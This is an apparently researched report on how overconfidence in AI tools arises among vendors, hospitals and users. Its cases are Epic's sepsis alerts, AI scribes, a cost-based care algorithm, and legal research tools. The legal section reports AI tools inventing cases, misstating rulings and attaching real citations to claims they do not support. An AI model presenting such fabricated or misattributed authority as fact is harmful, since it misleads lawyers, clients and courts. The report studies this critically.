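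When some errors remain unknown, a record that should lower confidence can raise it instead. In the worked example, the careful nurse's estimate would rise from 64% to 71% if only two of the four errors were known, but would fall to 10% if all four were.

### Fraud, hype and the market for lemons

In a fraud, the vendor knows that its claim is false, so it is not overconfident. Its customers may still be overconfident and may reinforce one another's confidence. Internal test results could show whether the vendor committed fraud or was overconfident. A regulator that punishes only false claims would not stop an overconfidence loop that began with a true claim.

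Hype is exaggerated enthusiasm, often about AI in general rather than one product. It can encourage the first purchases, but it can exist without anyone treating those purchases as evidence that the product works. A vendor that advertises modestly could still be part of an overconfidence loop if it and its customers took a long list of renewals as proof of accuracy.

George Akerlof's theory of the "market for lemons", named after bad used cars, predicts almost the opposite of overconfidence. Suppose half the tools on sale are good and worth $100,000 to a hospital, and half are poor and worth $20,000. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most $60,000. If a good tool costs $70,000 to make, its vendor leaves the market. Hospitals realise that only poor tools remain, and the price falls to $20,000. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply this theory to AI, arguing that buyers who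 cannot recognise quality "discount all claims equally".

Akerlof's buyers misjudge only individual tools, not the average, whereas buyers in an overconfidence loop overestimate the average too. Researchers could compare the two theories by asking many buyers how accurate they expect their tools to be and then measuring the tools' actual accuracy.

Both theories could still be partly true of the same market. A hospital that distrusts a vendor's claims may look for evidence from someone with nothing to sell, and a list of other hospitals that use the tool seems to provide it. But if those hospitals relied on the vendor's claims, the buyer is indirectly relying on them too.

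### One loop or three separate errors

Most of this evidence is also consistent with there being no loop. The vendor, the hospital and the nurse could each be overconfident for reasons unrelated to the other two. The vendor may test on easy cases, the hospital may have no staff to run a test, and the nurse may find confident output persuasive.

Many organisations can buy the same product without learning anything from each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues list several other reasons why people make the same choices, including the practical benefits of using what others use, concern for reputation and a liking for conformity. A hospital may buy the same software as its neighbour because new staff already know how to use it, whatever it thinks of the software's accuracy.

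A better test is to give one party information about another and see whether its own beliefs change. In a hospital that has not tested its alert tool, researchers could tell the nurses on half of the wards about the lack of testing, then ask all the nurses what share of alerts they expect to be correct. They could tell some purchasing committees that earlier customers had relied on the vendor's own figures. They could also show renewal figures to some of a vendor's product managers and ask all of them to estimate the product's error rate. If the three errors are separate, this information should not affect anyone's confidence. If there is a loop, the nurses and committees who received the information should become less confident, and the managers who saw strong renewals should become more confident.

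The evidence is stronger for a chain from vendor to user than for a complete loop. Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment showed that a stated accuracy figure can change how far people rely on a model, which supports the link from vendor to user. Evidence for the link from employer to user comes mainly from interviews, and the evidence that hospitals imitate each other is weak. Nobody seems to have measured whether renewals make vendors more confident, or tracked a belief about one product through all three parties and back.

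The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the errors are separate, each party needs its own remedy, and nurses who learn how often the alerts are wrong should keep that knowledge whatever the hospital believes. If the errors reinforce one another, the nurses' confidence could rise again as long as the hospital kept endorsing the tool, but correcting the vendor's original claim could lower all three parties' confidence.

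## Healthcare: sepsis alerts and clinical documentation

The Epic Sepsis Model is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in healthcare, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Several research teams have compared its alerts with patients' records, so it is a good case for checking whether vendors, hospitals and staff reinforce one another's overconfidence.

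Sepsis contributes to about a third of US hospital deaths. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," says intensive care doctor Tom Valley in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024). Hospitals therefore want a tool that warns staff before they suspect sepsis.

### The first version and the Michigan test

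Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The model combined items from a patient's record, including antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100, and updated it every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

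In June 2021, Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and other Michigan researchers published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of six, the model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or one in three. It raised an alert in 18% of stays, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those 843 patients, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

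Some news coverage misread both scores as accuracy rates. Tech Brew (2021) reported that Epic claimed to flag sepsis accurately 76% of the time, and that the model was actually correct 63% of the time. Those numbers are AUROCs, which measure how often a model ranks a patient with sepsis above a patient without it. Even a reader of this critical article could have concluded that the model caught nearly twice as many cases as it did.

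University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the two AUROCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although hospitals bill inconsistently. It also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

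### Alerts that repeat doctors' suspicions

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. At 10:15 the model finds the antibiotics in the record, raises the patient's score and sends an alert. At noon the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard test would count this as a correct prediction with almost two hours' warning, even though the doctor was already treating the patient.

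In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much version 1 benefited from such cases. They scored its predictions for 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan in three ways. The strictest counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these could mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

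| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of flagged patients with sepsis (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is the most relevant to a doctor who wants an early warning. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, and in that row the model's alerts were right about as often as random picks would have been. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

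The drop could have a cause other than copying doctors, since the record contains less information for any model to use early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used information such as vital signs and age. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the strictest test, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early data may therefore explain more than half of the drop, and reliance on doctors' orders some of the rest.

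An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion can still affect trust in the tool. Nurses who see an alert for a patient who does have sepsis may conclude that the model is good at finding it. In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, people came to trust a model that agreed with them. But sepsis alerts also interrupt busy staff with information they already have, so staff could just as easily become annoyed and ignore the next one.

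### Other hospitals and other Epic tools

The Michigan result was fairly typical. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65. Two of the studies come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so they probably count many of the same patients twice. The overlap makes little difference to the pooled result, because the nine hospitals in the third study average 0.65 on their own. AUROCs at those hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

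The full review covered 22 studies and more than 2.3 million patients. The table shows the five tools with at least two independent studies.

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC from independent studies | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
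| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The tools for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care all scored below the ranges Epic had reported, but some shortfalls are more serious than others. The readmission tool's AUROC was only 0.03 below its range. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients, who may be harder for the model to rank because so many of them are seriously ill. The third covered people aged 65 or older and found an AUROC of 0.82, still below Epic's figure but much closer to it.

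Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. Its spokesperson told TechTarget that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems.

### The second version

The validation Epic cited, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 patient encounters. Its co-authors include Wong and Singh from the 2021 Michigan study. Each of the four health systems adjusted version 2 with its own past records before using it.

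Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2. The independent scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so this time they supported the vendor's claim. On the same patients, version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 also did well when tested against the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

The table shows how version 2 performed when each health system's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases.

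| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis (PPV) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Even with a much better model, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. Thresholds also varied so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

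The 60% figure is less impressive in light of the table's last row. Epic advises against relying on a score from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total.

Doctors' reactions to the alerts could also have inflated the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, both of which are part of the sepsis definition the researchers used. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the launch, which suggests this effect was small.

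Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, where the model scored 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the results. Its AUROC was 0.89. The AUROC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test. Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, though perhaps not on every measure.

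The choice of patients also affected the AUROC. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wants the tool for its wards should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75 than to 0.89.

### One score per patient or one per prediction

Most of these AUROCs use the highest score each patient received, but staff on a ward see alerts one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 both ways at three Boston-area hospitals. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62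 and false alerts rose to 24 for every true one.

They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it covers only the last eight hours before onset, which leaves out earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to have short stays, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. But in the Boston data, silencing alerts for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alarm can suppress a later, correct alert. A hospital that silences alerts needs to test the model with silencing on.

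The 0.62 may be unusually low. The Boston hospitals used a version that nobody had adapted to their patients, and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 when they scored individual predictions over four hours. Even so, a vendor and a nurse could describe the same alerts very differently without either being wrong.

### Whether outside testing corrected the vendor

Epic's claims became more accurate after outside researchers tested version 1, but the tests may not have been the reason. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it began developing version 2 in February 2021 and released it in August 2022. If so, work on version 2 began four months before the Michigan paper appeared.

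The criticism could still have influenced the design. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* cites company documents showing that Epic had reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and changed its definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. These changes addressed the main weaknesses that outside researchers had identified.

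Epic said that the new definition, Sepsis-3, did not exist when it developed the first version of its model. But experts published Sepsis-3 in 2016, two years before Epic released that version, so Epic could have tested the finished model against the new definition.

The company also gave customers better information about version 2. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic reported a PPV of 14% to 20% at a sensitivity of 60% in its own validation. A buyer who read this would have expected most alerts to be false.

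Many customers kept the old model anyway. In May 2025, almost four years after the Michigan paper, Epic reported that 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, version 2 had reached 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

The work involved in switching may explain some of the delay. Epic recommends adapting version 2 with data from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters. A hospital with 40 encounters a day would need almost two and a half years of records and staff to prepare them. A hospital may therefore keep version 1 even if it no longer trusts it.

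### Evidence of a loop

The early history of version 1 fits the first part of the loop. Epic's figure overstated the model's reliability in use, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It is less clear that they adopted it because of the figure or because other hospitals had. They may have switched it on because it came with their records software.

Harris Health, a public health system in Houston, had good reason to be cautious when it launched version 1 of Epic's sepsis model in December 2022, about 18 months after the Michigan paper and after Epic had released version 2. It collected patient data before the launch for quality assurance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency encounters from 2023. Within six hours of an alert, 7.6% of flagged patients developed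 sepsis, and the alerts caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

Those figures depend heavily on the six-hour limit. Over the whole hospital visit, 31% of flagged patients had sepsis and the model flagged 41% of cases, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun. The study shows that published evidence did not stop Harris Health from buying version 1, but it does not explain why the hospital chose it, so it does not show that the hospital copied anyone.

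Staff do not seem to have trusted the alerts for long. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that version 1 sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. This counts against the idea that nurses and doctors kept trusting the tool because their hospital had adopted it. Staff who dismissed the alerts could still have felt reassured when none appeared, but they were not asked about this in any of these studies.

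The evidence is clearer that customers' results were presented as proof that the model worked. In the summer of 2021, MetroHealth in Cleveland reported a randomised trial of Epic's alert in its emergency department, saying that patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who had usual care. Healthcare IT News then interviewed an Epic executive about the results in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, which mentioned the critical Michigan study before the interview.

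The MetroHealth trial is much better evidence than a list of customers because it measured patient outcomes. It also shows that a model with mediocre accuracy can be useful. The alert went to pharmacists as well as doctors, which may have helped patients get antibiotics sooner even when a doctor already suspected sepsis. A buyer would be wrong to assume that the alert would work as well elsewhere. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, later co-wrote a study that found an AUROC of 0.77 for version 1 in a safety-net hospital's emergency department, well above the 0.63 found at Michigan.

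Other favourable evidence is weaker. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. But the hospital may also have started to recognise milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients died before the launch. If staff then identified 50 more patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survived, the death rate would fall from 20% to about 13% even if the alert saved no one.

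The evidence on sepsis alerts supports some links in the loop better than others. Version 1's errors went largely unmeasured for about three years, and favourable customer results helped Epic make its case. But there is no direct evidence that those results made Epic's staff more confident, and users' reported reaction was closer to distrust.

### AI-written clinical notes

AI scribes, the most common use of generative AI in US hospitals, listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Unlike a sepsis alert, a scribe has an immediate benefit that users can see.

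Abdelqader and colleagues cite a review that found consistent reductions in documentation time and burnout in outpatient care. In interviews about a pilot project, doctors said that scribes made their work less mentally demanding and helped them engage with patients. Their main concerns were the length and accuracy of the notes and the effort of editing them. The review left open how accurate the notes are, how well scribes work in emergency departments, and whether speech recognition works equally well across races and dialects.

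The benefits of AI scribes are better established than their reliability. A doctor can be right that a scribe saves half an hour a day and still overestimate how often its notes are correct. A renewed contract may therefore reflect the time saved rather than the accuracy of the notes.

Doctors can catch some of a scribe's mistakes because they took part in the conversation. They may notice if a note lists a drug that nobody mentioned. An omission is harder to catch, since the doctor has to remember what the note left out. Both kinds of error are easier to miss if the doctor reviews the notes at the end of the day, after seeing 20 patients.

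The measures a hospital is most likely to track can also improve when doctors check less carefully. Suppose a doctor normally spends five minutes writing each note, and checking a scribe's draft takes two minutes with a careful read or 30 seconds with a skim. Suppose also that 20 of 200 drafts contain a serious error. Skimming raises the time saved per note from three minutes to four and a half, even if the doctor misses more of those errors.

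| Over 200 notes | Careful check | Quick skim |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 10 hours | 15 hours |
| Serious errors the doctor corrects | 18 | 6 |
| Serious errors left in the record | 2 | 14 |

The drafts were identical in both columns, but the patients' records in the second ended up with seven times as many errors. A hospital that tracked only time saved and corrections would conclude that the scribe in the second column saved more time and made fewer mistakes. Later doctors might rely on those records, as might other AI tools that summarise them.

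A hospital could look for the remaining errors by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings. It would have to keep the recordings for a while, which creates a privacy risk. Abdelqader and colleagues list what happens to recordings among the questions clinicians now have to consider.

AI scribes meet several of the conditions for a loop. Hospitals have adopted them quickly, users like them, and errors can pass into the record unnoticed. But showing that users are overconfident would require comparing how accurate they think the notes are with how accurate the notes actually are. The dispute over Pieces Technologies' advertised hallucination rate did not settle the actual accuracy of even that one vendor's summaries.

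### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of need

A tool can pass a test and still be wrong about what its users care about. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health systems used to decide which patients should get extra help managing their care. Its developers trained it to predict future healthcare costs as a substitute for future health needs.

The algorithm ranked patients' need by their expected costs. If two patients were equally ill but one was likely to cost $10,000 and the other $7,000, it would rank the first as needier. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill patients of other races, in large part because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores and identified too few of them as needing help.

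A vendor that compared the algorithm's predictions with later bills could honestly report that they were accurate. Hospital staff would have had trouble noticing the problem, because that required comparing patients who received help with equally ill patients who did not. The case shows how an accurate figure can mislead buyers and errors can stay hidden. It does not show that health systems bought the algorithm because others had, or that their purchases made the vendor more confident.

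## Legal research tools and false citations

Lawyers are more likely than doctors or recruiters to find out that an AI tool was wrong. When a brief cites a case, the judge and the opposing lawyers can look it up, and a false citation helps the opposing side. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yet Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material made up by AI. Some of the lawyers had used research tools from vendors that said they had dealt with the problem.

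### How retrieval-augmented generation works and fails

A language model on its own answers from patterns it picked up in training, so it can produce a realistic citation to a case that never existed. This is one kind of hallucination, meaning false or unsupported output presented as fact. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the tool first searches for documents that seem relevant to the question, then gives them to the model to base its answer on. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam.

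A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw, the company's legal database. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes LexisNexis, the main competitor, advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The reasoning behind these claims is partly sound, since a model given the real case is less likely to invent one.

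But the search can return the wrong document. Many search systems look for similar text, whereas a legal document's relevance also depends on the court, jurisdiction and date. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept.

The model can also misstate what the right document says. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had decided. In other answers, it confused one side's argument with the court's ruling.

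Finally, a real citation may not support the claim attached to it. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided.

### The Stanford and Yale test

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they could not later drop questions that gave inconvenient results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted it as incomplete if the tool did not answer the question or gave no sources.

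The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, when the tool gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | about half |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may have favoured the legal tools, because GPT-4 had no database to search and the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

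With 202 questions, the hallucination rates have a margin of error of five to seven percentage points. Grading also involved judgement. A fourth person re-marked 48 answers without seeing the original marks and agreed with 85% of them. The tools were most accurate on the questions with false premises, so trick questions don't explain the results.

Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with the same rate of mistakes per word, about 31% of its full answers would have contained a mistake instead of 21%. Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools.

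### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, posted in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because the researchers could not get access to it. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on guidance written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product for general research questions. The objection was fair, and the tool left so many questions without a full answer because its source material was narrow.

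The researchers then got access to AI-Assisted Research and tested it in late May. It hallucinated nearly twice as often as the product Thomson Reuters had said they should not have used.

Thomson Reuters also said its internal tests showed a lower rate. It may have been right, since a company that tests on its customers' everyday questions could get a lower rate than researchers who look for weak points. But a critic quoted by LLRX complains that the vendors disputed the study's methods and pointed to unpublished data.

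After the test, LexisNexis released a new version of its tool and clarified its claim. The company wrote that it promises that all linked citations are free of hallucinations, but does not promise perfection.

### Real links in wrong answers

Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, each with three links to real cases, but 17 of the answers misstate the law. The vendor can truthfully advertise 100% hallucination-free linked citations because it counts links, while a researcher who counts answers can truthfully report a 17% hallucination rate. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet the vendor's standard.

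In its original advertisement, LexisNexis said the links grounded the tool's responses in "authoritative resources that can be relied upon with confidence". A lawyer could easily take this to mean that the responses themselves were reliable too.

A link can also make a wrong answer harder to spot, because a lawyer has to read a real case to learn that it says something else, whereas a search for an invented case finds nothing. A public defender who had read the cited cases said in an interview for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the tools' claims. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether each cited authority supports the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case.

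### Later tests

The 17% to 33% range describes products from early 2024. In February 2025, the US testing company Vals AI published the study that law librarians had praised, but the study did not cover legal research. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the published results, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) tested AI tools on legal research. Law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers, and lawyers and librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. On a combined score, the AI products got 74% to 78%, and practising lawyers who worked without generative AI got 69%.

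Graders could give partial credit, so these accuracy scores do not mean that one answer in five was wrong. The scores also can't be used to tell whether legal tools have improved since 2024, because the questions and grading were different. The lawyers may have lost marks for writing shorter answers that left out parts of the model answer. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked with Vals, told Artificial Lawyer (*Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, 2025) that the test did not include preparing research for court filings, the task that has caused the biggest problems with public chatbots.

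Vals AI's benchmark lacked the tools that most US lawyers know. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). vLex said the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals lets any vendor withdraw before publication, so the published scores come only from vendors willing to release them and may be higher than a full set would be.

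*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes Thomson Reuters' own benchmark, in which experienced attorneys reviewed the work of the company's CoCounsel assistant on 50 complex tasks. Such tasks may be closer to real legal work than single questions are, but Alexander is the company's vice president for CoCounsel's reliability, and the company chose the benchmark.

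Vendors have begun to advertise their tools for harder tasks. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's offer to search the laws of all 50 states at once and deliver "current and thorough findings". In the Vals test, every participant struggled with the one question that required a 50-state survey. Vals expects a tool built for such surveys to do much better, so the result may not apply to Westlaw's product.

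Newer models do not always cite more accurately. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 made up citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.1.

### How many false citations reach the courts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. By November 23, 2026, it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

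Charlotin's total counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many ended in a warning. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, analysed the 1,492 US entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

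The overall number of cases Charlotin logs has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions, and the fall could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to detect. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases.

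A lawyer deciding whether to trust a tool needs to know how often AI-assisted filings contain an error. That rate cannot be calculated from *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), published by Clio, which sells legal software and owns vLex. The paper reports about 955 documented cases of AI hallucinations among roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023. This works out at one in 42,000, which makes the problem look tiny, but most of those 40 million cases probably contained no AI-written brief, and nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed.

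### Cases involving paid tools and judges

General chatbots account for most of the cases in which the tool is known. Vaquill AI found that 117 of the US lawyers' cases named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes one of the latter in detail. Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his prison sentence, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft of the brief. The judges became suspicious partly because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every authority in the brief was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited. The brief also said that the court had reversed a tougher sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it.

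Other entries in Charlotin's database list LexisNexis products. In *Chaney v. Transdev*, a California federal court fined a lawyer $2,500 over three invented cases, and the database lists the tool as Lexis+ Protégé. If that is right, the tool produced the error that vendors said RAG would prevent, although the entry does not record whether the citations had links.

Such entries often depend on what lawyers tell the court, and a lawyer may prefer to blame a respected product. In *Fletcher*, Heather Hersh filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations. She named several legal databases as her sources, including two AI products, but the Fifth Circuit did not believe her account and did not establish which tool was responsible.

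Judges and arbitrators, who are supposed to catch false citations, can also miss them or introduce them. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State*. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used hallucinated material in that case. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

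### The duty to check

Courts have held lawyers responsible for what they file, whichever tool they used. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that lawyers must understand how a technology can mislead them "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", citing the study by Magesh and colleagues. It also held that Howe should not have left nonlawyer staff to supervise the AI's work. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

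The Fifth Circuit had considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing rules already required accuracy and reminded lawyers of them instead. In *Fletcher*, it fined Hersh $2,500 and said that ignorance of the risks was no longer an excuse. California may go further. Its State Bar has proposed a rule explicitly requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

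### Why lawyers still file false citations

Vendors' claims can explain only some of these cases. Most of the lawyers whose tool is known used general chatbots, which LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made no promises about. Howe told the court that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, and the opinion does not mention any advertising. He may have trusted CoCounsel because it came from Westlaw. Lawyers have relied on Westlaw's database for decades, and could easily extend that trust to an AI tool that writes about the cases in the database.

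Better policies may not be enough either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a Delaware judge fined Richard Rollo $2,500 in November 2026. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. Rollo was piloting Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. When the other side pointed out false quotations in it, he removed the quotation marks but left the wrong descriptions of the cases. The judge spared the firm because of its safeguards.

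Rollo presumably knew about hallucinations, so ignorance probably doesn't explain his mistake. Haste is more plausible, but it doesn't fit every case. Howe spent six hours adding to CoCounsel's first draft, enough time to look up three quotations. He may have assumed that a well-written draft had accurate citations, which would be an example of automation bias.

Some lawyers may also decide that checking isn't worth the time. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each with a 2% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If courts catch half of such briefs and fine the lawyer $3,000, the median amount in Vaquill AI's analysis, the expected fine is about $500. Checking all 20 citations at ten minutes each takes 200 minutes, which costs $1,000 at $300 an hour. A lawyer who considered only the fine would skip the check, even if they knew how reliable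 the tool was. The calculation leaves out harm to the client, lost fees and a damaged reputation, any of which could make checking worthwhile.

Most of the US cases involve people representing themselves. No organisation chose the tool for them, so a loop could form only between them and the vendor. Some have also seen misleading advertising. DoNotPay sold consumers a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had not tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

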